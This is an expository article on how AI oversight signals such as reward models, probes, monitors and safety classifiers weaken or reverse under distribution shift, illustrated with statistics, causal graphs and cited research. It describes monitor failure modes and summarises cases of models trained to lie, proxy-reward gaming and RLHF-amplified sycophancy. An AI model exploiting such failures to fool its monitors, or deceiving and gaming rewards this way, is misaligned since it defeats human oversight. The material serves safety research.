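# When oversight signals reverse sign under distribution shift

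## What does it mean for an oversight signal to reverse?

An oversight signal is a score that people use to judge or steer an AI system. Companies that build large language models use such scores to pick which answers a model should learn to give, and to catch requests for help with, say, a cyberattack. The score stands in for a property that people care about but that is slow or expensive to check case by case, such as the quality of an answer, its truth or the harm in a request. This property is the signal's target. People trust the signal because higher scores went with more of the target on the data where its makers built and checked it.

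The inputs an oversight signal receives in use differ from those its developers tested it on, a difference called distribution shift. For example, users write longer prompts, attackers invent new tricks, and the overseen model is trained further. This shift often weakens the relationship between the signal and its target. Sometimes it causes sign reversal, where higher scores go with less of the target.

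### Four kinds of signal

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers ask people which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, then fit the model so that the preferred response tends to score higher. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response *y* to response *y′* to σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where *r* is the score and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that training is therefore logistic regression on score differences. Because only differences enter the formula, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a lone score of 7 has no meaning. Developers use the finished reward model to train a language model towards high-scoring responses,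 or to pick the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, which is called best-of-*N* selection.

A probe is much smaller, usually a linear classifier that turns a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer) into one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind builds probes to catch cyberattack requests. The researchers collect prompts labeled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, save the activations from a middle layer, and train the probe to predict the label. In use, a score above a fixed threshold triggers a safeguard. The probe adds almost no computation because the language model computes its activations anyway.

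A monitor is any system, however it is built, that scores another model's inputs, reasoning, activations or actions for signs of misbehaviour. Many monitors are language models that developers prompt to review a transcript, but a probe can also serve as a monitor. Kramár and colleagues combine the two. Their probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones, under a tenth of the total, to a language model.

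Safety classifiers sit between a user and a model and block harmful content. To build the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers listed categories of harmful and permissible content, generated synthetic training examples from the list, and trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model writes back. A later version, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026), refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000.

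### Measuring the relation

Correlation, the most familiar measure, runs from 1, when signal and target rise together along a straight line, through 0 to −1, when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Two other measures depend only on order. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the signal gives the better response the higher score, and chance is 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the target is a yes or no. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful reasoning in language models, defines it as the probability that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, plus half the probability of a tie. Chance is 0.5.

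The table lists six responses, few enough to compute all of this by hand. A careful human grader ranked their quality from 6 (best) to 1 (worst) and counted the top three as acceptable. The last column is ten minus the signal.

| Response | Quality | Acceptable | Signal | Reversed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | yes | 9 | 1 |
| B | 5 | yes | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | yes | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | no | 5 | 5 |
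| E | 2 | no | 2 | 8 |
| F | 1 | no | 1 | 9 |

The six responses form 15 pairs. The signal orders all of them correctly except one, where it scores D above C, so its pairwise accuracy is 14/15, or 93%. AUROC counts only the nine pairs that contain one acceptable and one unacceptable response. The signal orders eight of these correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Its correlation with quality is 0.96.

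Reversing the signal makes every correct pair wrong and the single wrong pair correct. Pairwise accuracy drops to 1/15, or 7%, AUROC drops to 1/9, or 0.11, and the correlation falls to −0.96. In general, reversing a score changes an AUROC of *a* to 1 − *a*.

### Weaker, uninformative, miscalibrated, reversed

When people say a signal "broke" on new data, they can mean any of four failures, which need different repairs.

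A signal weakens when its AUROC falls from, say, 0.95 to 0.70. It makes more mistakes, but acting on it still beats guessing.

An uninformative signal no longer has any relation to what it is meant to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example in which a legal reasoning model was trained on a proxy reward built from surface features of the text, mainly length. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward stayed flat, averaging 0.03 in the second half of training, while the proxy averaged 1.02. The running correlation between the two stayed near zero and was often slightly negative. The paper rightly does not call this anti-correlation, since noise around a correlation of zero also produces small negative values.

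Miscalibration shifts the scores without changing their order. Suppose the threshold is 4.5 for the six responses above, so that A, B and D pass. If every score is four points higher on new data, all six pass, including F. The filter is then useless, though the AUROC is still 8/9. *SIFT* proves more generally that even a perfect ranking does not determine where the scores fall relative to a fixed threshold. Moving the threshold fixes the problem. Best-of-*N* selection needs no fix, because adding a constant to every candidate's score does not change which candidate scores highest.

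Published error rates often mix this failure with weakening. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that one common design flagged long prompts too often. They measured false alarms and misses at a threshold chosen on other data. Such error rates can get worse because the ranking has become less accurate, because the scores have drifted, or both, and on their own they don't show whether the signal has reversed.

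A reversed signal ranks cases in the opposite of the correct order. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured a nearly perfect reversal. He trained Gemma-2-9B, Google's open model, in a game that rewards it for telling an ally the true value of a secret bit and telling a rival the false value. A probe that he had fitted to detect the true bit in conversations with the ally scored an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with the rival, averaged over three training runs.

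A reversed signal with an AUROC of 0.006 carries as much information about the order of cases as a good one with an AUROC of 0.994, because flipping the score turns one into the other. Flipping does not help at an AUROC of 0.5. To use a reversed signal, someone has to know that it has reversed, which takes cases with known answers from the new data. They also have to know where the reversal stops, because flipping the score ruins it wherever the old relation still holds. Jayabahu cautions that the flipped probe ranks conversations by some feature related to the truth, and that feature cannot be identified from the data he fitted the probe on.

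### Why reversal does more damage than noise

Most oversight signals are used to select something, such as the response to keep, the behaviour to reinforce, or the transcript to send to a human reviewer. Suppose we pick two of the six responses at random and keep the higher scorer. The average quality of the response kept is 4.6 with the good signal, 3.5 with a coin toss (the average of all six), and 2.4 with the reversed signal. If we choose among all six at once, the figures are 6, 3.5 and 1. Stronger selection makes the good signal more useful and the reversed one more harmful, but doesn't change the average result of choosing at random.

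Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses reward models; sycophancy is a model's habit of endorsing what the user already believes.) Let *g* be any property of a response and let *U* be the share of the model's possible responses that score no higher than this one. Best-of-*N* selection then changes the average of *g* by

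*N* · Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)).

Cov is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. If the signal is pure noise with respect to *g*, the covariance is zero and selection wastes computing time without making the responses worse. If high-scoring responses have less of *g*, the covariance is negative and selection lowers *g*. When *N* is large, the power *N* − 1 puts nearly all the weight on the top scores, so the effect of selection depends mainly on how the signal relates to *g* among the top-scoring responses.

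A reversed monitor is also worse than a random one. Suppose reviewers can read 1% of transcripts and choose the ones the monitor scores as most suspicious. They would catch about 1% of the bad cases if the scores were random, but none if the scores were fully reversed, unless nearly every transcript is bad.

Truly random scores are less common than one might expect, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human preference data in which a growing share of the labels had been randomly swapped. At a 50% swap, the labels carry no information about preference, yet the scores still correlated with response length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. A signal with no information about its target can still rank responses by some other property, and selection will then increase that property.

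### When two measures disagree

The measures so far have all changed sign together, but they don't have to. Suppose a reward model scores pairs of answers, one that agrees with a user's mistaken belief and one that corrects it. The agreeing answer wins 90% of the comparisons by 1 point each and loses the other 10% by 20 points each. It is ahead on win rate but behind on average score, because its average margin is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points.

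Shapira and colleagues prove in Lemma 8 that the learned reward can be lower on average for agreeing answers no matter how close to 100% the rate at which human raters prefer agreement, even when the preferences fully fit the Bradley–Terry model. The proof splits the agreeing answers into a typical group that nearly always wins and a rare group that nearly always loses. As the rare group's chance of winning approaches zero, its Bradley–Terry score falls without limit and pulls the average for agreeing answers below zero.

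This shows that the disagreement is possible, but it requires rather extreme numbers. Raters prefer agreement about 70% of the time if four fifths of the agreeing answers win 87.5% of their comparisons and the remaining fifth win almost none. For the average log-odds to be negative, that remaining fifth must win fewer than one in 2,400. A 90% win rate would require far more extreme odds. Milder disagreements, in which two measures of strength differ but no sign changes, are easier to find. When 10% of the training labels in *Aligning to Illusions* were swapped, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, while the score margin between better and worse responses shrank noticeably.

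The right measure depends on what the signal is used for. If every correcting answer in the 90% example scores 0 and half of the candidates are agreeing, best-of-two selection raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 70%, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Training on the same reward model, with the same scores, can make agreement rarer or more common. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β*r*) and rescales, where β is the strength of the optimisation. For very small β, the average score determines the effect, and agreement becomes rarer. Above a β of about 0.09, the many small wins outweigh the few large losses, and agreement becomes more common.

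### Three relations that can change sign

"The signal reversed" can also refer to three different relations, and a signal may have opposite signs in two of them.

In the simplest kind of reversal, the association between scores and response quality changes sign on new data. Higher scores went with better responses in the test set but go with worse ones in deployment. Jayabahu's probe is an example.

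The association between a signal and quality can also reverse within a subgroup. A reward model may give high scores to all answers to easy questions, which also tend to be good answers, and still rank the answers to each question in the wrong order. The correlation between score and quality is then positive when all questions are pooled but negative within each question, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Best-of-*N* selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the positive pooled correlation is irrelevant to it.

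The remaining relation is an effect, namely whether the target goes up or down when someone does something that raises the score. No association can establish this. The standard tool for thinking about it is the causal graph, which has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to what it affects. *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains that a missing arrow means the person drawing the graph assumes no causal relationship there.

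Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, use gum disease to explain confounders, mediators and colliders. People who own more bookshelves have less gum disease because wealthier and better-educated people buy more books and also see the dentist more often. Social position is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate. A mediator is a step on the way from cause to effect. For example, higher social position improves people's knowledge of oral hygiene, and that knowledge reduces disease. A collider is a common effect. Poor plaque control and a faulty immune response both cause gum disease, so if a patient with clean teeth has the disease anyway, the dentist will suspect the immune system. The two causes may be unrelated in the general population, but they become related among patients with the disease because of how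 that group was selected.

Response length can play the same role in a reward model as the bookshelves. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable, user engagement, that makes responses both better and longer. Human preference in the simulation depends only on content. Because the reward model receives only a noisy measurement of content, and longer responses in the data are better, it gives length a weight of about 0.53 per unit. Padding a response therefore raises its reward but has no effect on its quality. If readers also disliked the padding, the effect would be negative, even though length and quality would still be positively associated in the collected data. Medical researchers call this the surrogate paradox when a drug improves a test result but harms the patient.

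## What kinds of shift reverse an association instead of weakening it?

For the simulated reward model, response length was a shortcut feature, meaning that it correlated with the target in the fitting data but wasn't part of it. Many oversight signals probably respond partly to their target and partly to a shortcut feature. New data can remove or reverse the correlation between the target and the shortcut feature, with very different effects on the signal.

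### The covariance condition

Let *c* be the target and *z* the shortcut feature, and let the signal be

*s* = *a*·*c* + *b*·*z*,

where *a* and *b* are positive weights. Since the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances,

Cov(*s*, *c*) = *a*·Var(*c*) + *b*·Cov(*c*, *z*).

Var(*c*) is the variance of the target, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, and it is never negative. The other term is negative whenever shortcut and target move in opposite directions. The signal reverses only when that term outweighs the variance term, which happens when

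Cov(*c*, *z*) < −(*a*/*b*)·Var(*c*).

Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so that the signal weights the shortcut twice as heavily as the target. The target and the shortcut are each a yes or a no, coded +1 and −1 and equally common, so both have variance 1. If the shortcut agrees with the target in a share *m* of cases, their correlation is ρ = 2*m* − 1, and the signal's correlation with the target is (1 + 2ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ).

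| Cases where the shortcut agrees with the target | Correlation of shortcut and target | Correlation of signal and target | AUROC of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 25% | −0.5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.45 | 0.19 |

Suppose the developers fitted and tested the signal on data like the top row. If the shortcut then stops carrying any information, the signal drops to the second row, much weaker but still better than guessing. The correlation turns negative only when the shortcut is wrong in more than 75% of cases. AUROC falls below 0.5 a little sooner, when the shortcut is wrong in more than 71%. The thresholds differ because the signal has large margins where the shortcut is right and small ones where it is wrong, so a few large correct margins can keep the correlation positive even when most comparisons are wrong.

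By the same formula, a signal can reverse only if the shortcut moves the score more than the target does, meaning that *b* times the standard deviation of the shortcut exceeds *a* times that of the target. This is because a covariance can never be lower than minus the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). A shift can create this condition without changing the weights if the target varies less in the new data. If Var(*c*) falls from 1 to 0.25 in the example, a correlation of −0.25 between shortcut and target is enough to bring the signal to zero, where it took −0.5 before. The target varies little when all the candidates are about equally good, and best-of-*N* selection often has to choose among such candidates.

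Some shifts cannot reverse a signal. Adding a constant to every score does not change its covariance with the target. Adding random noise unrelated to the target moves the correlation towards zero without crossing it. Changing how common the target is does not affect AUROC, provided that the positive and negative cases each look the same as before, because AUROC compares one positive case with one negative case at a time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally distinguishes subpopulation shift, in which the frequency of the labels changes, from mechanism shift, in which the distribution of the inputs for a given label changes. For a yes-or-no target, only mechanism shift can make an AUROC cross 0.5.

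A signal can start to increase prediction error without reversing, though. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulated predictions made with and without a proxy for one of the variables that affect the outcome, disturbing one variable at a time. Including the proxy lowered the error as long as the proxy stayed reliable, but once its random noise grew heavy enough, the model without it did better. That noise does not change the sign of the proxy's covariance with the outcome. It made the proxy too unreliable for the weight the model had learned to give it, and a smaller weight would have fixed the problem.

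Real signals combine far more than two features. Let *x* be the list of features, let *w* hold the weights that would give the target and *v* the weights the signal actually uses, and let Σ be the table of covariances among the features in the new data. Then

Cov(*s*, *c*) = *w*ᵀΣ*v*,

and the sign of this product is the sign of the association. In the example above, *w* is (1, 0) and *v* is (1, 2). The ordinary cosine of the angle between those two lists of weights is 0.45 in every row of the table, including the bottom one. Comparing the weights directly therefore cannot reveal a reversal, because the reversal comes from Σ.

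*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) connects this product to a probe's AUROC. The paper compares an old probe with a reference probe trained on the new data. Their similarity is *w*ᵀΣ*v* divided by the standard deviations of the two probes' scores, and it lies between −1 and 1. The paper assumes that positive and negative cases are equally common, that scores follow a bell curve within each class, and that the reference is the best linear probe for the task. Under these assumptions, the similarity and the old probe's AUROC both rise steadily with the average score of the positive class minus that of the negative class, relative to the spread within each class. When this difference is zero, the similarity is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, so a negative similarity means an AUROC below 0.5. If the reference probe separates the classes well,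 a similarity of −0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.21. Correlation and AUROC reversed at different points in the table above because the scores there do not follow bell curves. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) calls the similarity an almost perfect predictor of how truth probes transfer between domains.

Reward models and language-model monitors are not linear, so *a* and *b* may vary with the kind of input. The condition still applies in any region where these weights are roughly constant.

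### A change in the mix of cases

A company's traffic might move from mostly casual questions to mostly programming, while casual questions and programming questions each stay just as they were. Here the task type influences both the score and the quality of the answer:

signal ← task type → target

There may be a further relation between signal and target within each type. The law of total covariance separates the two. Writing *T* for the task type,

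Cov(*s*, *c*) = E[Cov(*s*, *c* | *T*)] + Cov(E[*s* | *T*], E[*c* | *T*]).

E stands for an average, and the bar means "within a given type". The first term on the right is the average covariance within types, and the second is the covariance between the types' averages.

Suppose easy tasks average 4 on both signal and target, hard tasks average 0 on both, and the covariance within each type is −1. The judge scores answers to easy tasks higher on average, but within each type it tends to prefer worse answers. If a share *p* of tasks is easy, the between-type term is 16*p*(1 − *p*). With an even mix, the total covariance is −1 + 4 = +3, so the signal looks good. The total falls to +0.44 when 90% of tasks are easy, reaches zero at about 93%, and is −0.24 at 95%. It is also negative when more than about 93% of tasks are hard.

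The signal's causal relation to the target stayed the same throughout. The relation within each type was negative from the start, but an even mix of types hid it. Someone who measured only the pooled covariance would report a sudden reversal at 93% and might look for a change in the model or the users that never happened.

This is Simpson's paradox, named after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. A comparison of two kidney stone treatments is a classic dataset.

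| | Open surgery | Closed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% success (81 of 87) | 87% success (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% success (192 of 263) | 69% success (55 of 80) |
| All patients | 78% success (273 of 350) | 83% success (289 of 350) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the closed procedure for both small and large kidney stones, but a lower one overall, because doctors had used it mainly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Large stones made up 75% of the open surgery cases and only 23% of the closed ones. If half the patients in each group had had large stones, open surgery would have succeeded in 83% of cases and the closed procedure in 78%.

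The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) lists the conditions for such a reversal. The grouping variable has to be related to both of the others, as stone size was to treatment and to success. The association cannot reverse if every group has the same ratio of treated to untreated patients, or if the worst success rate under one treatment is higher than the best rate under the other. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, 3% or fewer of randomly filled tables showed a reversal. This low rate is little reassurance to someone auditing an oversight signal, because real data are not random tables and analysts can divide the same data in many ways, such as by topic, language, length or user.

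### When to split the data

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that the numbers alone cannot settle whether to use the finer table or the pooled one. Suppose the kidney stone table instead described two drugs, and its rows showed whether the patient's blood pressure was normal or high after treatment. With the same numbers, the second drug would have given 270 of its 350 patients normal blood pressure, against 87 of 350 for the first. Normalising blood pressure is part of how the drug works, so comparing patients within a row would leave out that benefit. The pooled figures, which favour the second drug, are therefore the ones to use.

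The two stories have different graphs. Stone size is a common cause (treatment ← stone size → success), and blood pressure is a step on the way (treatment → blood pressure → success). Pearl points out that either graph can generate any table the other can, so no statistical test on the table will distinguish them. Under his back-door criterion, splitting by a variable reveals the effect of a treatment if the treatment does not affect the variable, directly or indirectly, and the variable blocks every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Splitting by a common cause blocks the path through it. A path through a collider is already blocked, and splitting by the collider opens it.

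He also gives a reason why the paradox bothers people. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, as long as the action does not change the sizes of the groups. People read the table as showing the effect of treatment, and under that reading a reversal by stone size is impossible.

Critics dispute this causal explanation of why the reversal is surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues. In each of two bags, the big marbles have a higher ratio of red to blue than the small ones, but after someone pours both bags into a box, the small marbles have the higher ratio. The reversal is still surprising, though the example doesn't involve cause and effect. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, add that the right table to use can depend on the question,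 even when the data and background are the same.

Their point applies well to oversight signals, because two uses of the same score can require different tables. Best-of-*N* selection depends only on the relation within prompts, so in the example with easy and hard tasks it would pick worse answers both before and after the shift. A monitor that sends the most suspicious 1% of all transcripts to reviewers compares transcripts across every type of task, so it depends on the pooled association, which a change in the mix of tasks can reverse. Pearl's criterion applies to questions about effects, such as what happens to quality if someone trains the model to raise its score, and answering those questions requires the graph.

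The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations is large in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded several candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The grades correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-graded of four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, so the judge's signal was weak but not reversed.

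Landesberg's figures also show how easily a reversal could have gone unnoticed. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the law of total covariance, the ordering of answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. If the correlation within prompts had been equally strong but negative, the pooled correlation would have been about 0.35, which many developers would accept. Even a perfectly backwards ranking within each prompt would have left it positive, at 0.19.

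A predictor can fail on a new group even when the association has not reversed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested language models on invented data about students, in which hours of study correlated with grades at 0.63 overall but at about −0.96 within each subgroup. Models did especially badly when they saw examples from one subgroup and had to predict grades in another, although the correlation had the same sign and was nearly as strong in both. The subgroups had different baseline grades, so a rule learned from one could give predictions that were far off for every student in another and still rank those students correctly.

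### Selection on a common effect

Auditors rarely see every case. Suppose reviewers read a transcript if the monitor flagged it or if a user reported harm, and suppose users report all the harmful ones. The graph then has two arrows meeting at the point of escalation:

signal → escalation ← target

Escalation is therefore a collider. Consider 1,000 transcripts.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
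| Flagged | 300 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 300 |

A monitor flags half of 1,000 transcripts. Of the flagged transcripts, 60% are harmful, compared with 40% of the unflagged ones, so flags have a weak positive correlation with harm (+0.2). Reviewers see only transcripts that are flagged or harmful, which excludes 300. Among the remaining 700, 60% of the flagged transcripts are still harmful, but all of the unflagged ones are, because unflagged transcripts reach reviewers only if they are harmful. The correlation is now −0.4, and the AUROC has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3.

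This is Berkson's paradox. Pearl illustrates it with two independent coin tosses. Once you know that at least one coin came up tails, learning that one shows heads tells you that the other shows tails. The monitor in the example works as well as it did before the audit, and its causal relation to harm is unchanged. The association reverses only because the audit looks only at escalated cases. If the company flipped the monitor's scores in response, it would make a weak monitor worse than chance on the company's traffic.

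In the table, the sign of the association changes once auditors see fewer than 44% of the transcripts that are neither flagged nor harmful, provided that they see all the others. With a stronger monitor, they could miss more of these transcripts before the sign changed. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that the direction of the distortion depends on how the two causes of selection combine. If having both multiplies the chance of selection by exactly the product of their separate effects, unrelated causes stay unrelated in the sample. A smaller joint effect creates a negative association, and a larger one creates a positive association. In the audit, a transcript that is flagged and harmful is no more likely to reach auditors than one that is only flagged, so the distortion is strongly negative.

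The pandemic produced real cases of this kind. Early in 2020, British testing covered mainly frontline health workers and patients ill enough to need hospital care. Griffith and colleagues explain that health workers would seem to have relatively mild disease in such data, whatever their true risk, because most of the others tested had severe symptoms. They also discuss ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs. Among users of a symptom-tracking app, people who took these drugs were twice as likely to report Covid-19 based on symptoms. Among users who had taken a test, the association reversed and the drugs looked mildly protective. Since health may affect both who uses the app and who gets tested, neither figure can be taken as the true effect.

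Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024), in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, corrected for a selection effect that seemed to have reversed an association. Published studies had found a higher risk of death from Covid-19 among ethnic minorities, but among patients admitted to a London hospital trust, Black patients appeared to have a lower risk. National records suggested that the hospital saw more Black patients who would recover, because among people who survived, Black people were almost twice as likely as White people to have been in hospital with the disease. The researchers weighted each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of admission, so that patients of a kind rarely admitted counted for more. This brought the result into line with the published studies. They had assumed that 90% of those who died had been in hospital, when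 the London figure was between 72% and 82%, but the correction still worked when they varied this and other assumptions.

The same arithmetic would work for the transcripts. If reviewers read a random tenth of the 300 unremarkable ones and counted each ten times, the correlation would return to +0.2. If they read none, weighting cannot help, because the escalated cases alone don't show how the monitor does on the rest.

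According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, splitting results by a collider, or by something the collider causes, introduces the same problem as dropping cases. An analyst who keeps all 1,000 transcripts but reports separate figures for escalated and unescalated ones still creates the negative correlation in the escalated group.

A reversal produced by selection is a real problem when the selected cases are the ones that matter. A reviewer who uses the monitor's flag to decide which escalated transcripts to read first would read them in the wrong order. The reversal also matters if developers train a new signal on escalated cases and then run it on everything. The new signal would treat a flag as evidence of innocence, which is correct among escalated transcripts but wrong in general. Griffith and colleagues make a similar point about medical prediction. A model built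 on people tested in London can do well on people tested in north-east England if the same kinds of people get tested in both places, but it will do worse on the population as a whole.

In AI evaluation, Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what happens when researchers keep only correct answers. Their subject is whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. The test edits a step in an arithmetic problem and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Let *A* be 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, and let *C* be 1 when the model answered the original problem correctly. The average of *A* among correct answers is E[*AC*]/E[*C*], so keeping only those answers changes the measured rate by

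E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = Cov(*A*, *C*)/P(*C* = 1).

The gap was +7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, and it was positive in all four model deployments they tested. They used the law of total covariance to split the covariance by the number of operations in a problem, and found that differences between shorter and longer problems made up 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3. They leave the rest unexplained.

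Pan and Pan also derive how a collider could contribute. A model may get a problem right because it relies on its written reasoning or because it has a shortcut to the answer, so the two become associated among correct answers. Under some conditions, this would make the less faithful of two models look more faithful. Pan and Pan did not observe this reversal or test the conditions for it, and their detector found no use of shortcuts in the main experiments. Their data show selection inflating a score by several points, a much weaker effect than a reversal.

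### A shortcut that points the other way

The table of correlations at the start of this section reached its bottom row because the shortcut itself came to disagree with the target. One graph for this has two routes from target to signal:

target → signal

target → shortcut → signal

An association reverses when the shortcut increases with the target in the fitting data but decreases as the target increases in the new setting. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* similarly defines spurious features as those whose distribution for a given label changes with the setting, while core features keep the same distribution.

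This structure can change how the target affects the signal. Suppose the shortcut rises by β for each unit increase in the target. Raising the target by one unit then raises the score by *a* + *b*β, where *a* is the direct effect and *b*β is the effect through the shortcut. With the earlier weights of 1 and 2, the score rises by 2.2 when β = 0.6 and falls by 0.6 when β = −0.8. For example, a reward model that learned to score long answers higher might be used on questions where the best reply is a brief "I don't know". Correcting an answer to one of these questions also shortens it, so the reward model gives the corrected answer a lower score.

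A different graph can produce the same numbers. The target and the shortcut may share a common cause without either affecting the other:

target ← common cause → shortcut

Perhaps difficult topics make answers both longer and worse. The correlation between signal and quality can again be −0.45. But if someone improves an answer without changing its length, the score still goes up by 1. Quality has the same direct effect on the score as before, and only the relationship between length and quality has changed. The correlation alone doesn't distinguish these two situations, even though a developer should expect different results from improving the model's answers in each.

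*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* simulates the common-cause version. A spurious feature correlates positively with the outcome in one environment and negatively in the other. A model fitted to all the features in the first environment had about 18 times its training error in the second. Collecting more training data didn't shrink the ratio, because a larger sample only estimates the old relation more precisely. A predictor restricted to the causal feature had a steady error throughout. The factor of 18 doesn't by itself show that the predictions as a whole had reversed, since that depends on the weights, as the covariance condition shows.

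*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) provides another example of how much the weights matter. Its dataset has two features. Feature A matches the label perfectly in training and in testing. Feature B, the shortcut, appears in 10% of positive and 90% of negative training examples, but in 80% of positive and 20% of negative test examples, so its correlation with the label reverses from −0.8 to about +0.6. A linear score that adds points for A and subtracts points for B would still rank every test case correctly if it gave A more weight than B. If it gave B more weight, its test AUROC would be 0.36. A classifier has no need to give B more weight when A predicts the label perfectly. The risk is greater when the core feature is noisy or hard to learn and the shortcut is easy to learn.

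Image benchmarks offer more natural examples, and they suggest that new data more often make a shortcut unreliable than reverse it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) discusses Camelyon17, a set of medical images with training data from three hospitals and test data from a fourth. A classifier may learn quirks in how the three hospitals stained or collected their samples. Those quirks can mislead it at the fourth hospital, but there is no particular reason for them to be associated with the opposite diagnosis there. This resembles the row of the table in which the shortcut is right half the time.

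Classifiers trained to detect blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, typically learn to treat being a man as evidence against it, because the data contain very few blond men. This shortcut is right for most people in the data and wrong for a minority, blond men and non-blond women. In a new collection consisting mainly of that minority, being a man would go with being blond, and a classifier that relied heavily enough on gender would rank blond people below the rest overall. This reversal requires only a change in the proportions of the groups, not in how people in any group look. The same classifier could still rank blond people above the rest among men alone or among women alone. Researchers have also reversed a shortcut on purpose, most famously in Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit goes with one label in training and the other in testing.

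Outside such benchmarks, a shortcut is unlikely to end up wrong in more than three quarters of cases by accident. Something usually has to drive the error rate that high, as Jayabahu's game did by rewarding the model for lying to its rival. People who want bad content to score well have a similar motive to give it whatever features the signal has learned to associate with good content. For reward models, the obvious candidates are length and formatting.

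## How can an intervention raise a signal and lower the target?

Even if the association between a signal and its target has the same sign in every dataset, it may not show how the target changes when someone acts to raise the signal. Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades because drug trials often measure a surrogate outcome that appears quickly, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome that matters, such as death.

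*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. Later papers often require only that the surrogate be positively associated with the outcome. Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox requires at least one of three things: a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, a confounder of the surrogate and the outcome, or a treatment that affects the surrogate in different patients from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome.

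### Three routes to the paradox

A direct effect changes the outcome without going through the surrogate:

treatment → surrogate → outcome

treatment → outcome

Let *A* be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Let *S* be the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, with higher values better for both, and suppose *Y* = *S* + γ*A*. If the treatment raises *S* by 1 and γ is −1.5, each treated patient gains 1 through the surrogate and loses 1.5 directly, so *Y* falls by 0.5. Within each group, patients with higher *S* still have higher *Y*.

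*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on surrogates for survival, gives the example of a drug with lethal side effects. A bigger improvement in the surrogate still predicts longer survival if the side effects are unrelated to the size of that improvement, but if they grow in proportion to it, improving the surrogate may not help patients at all.

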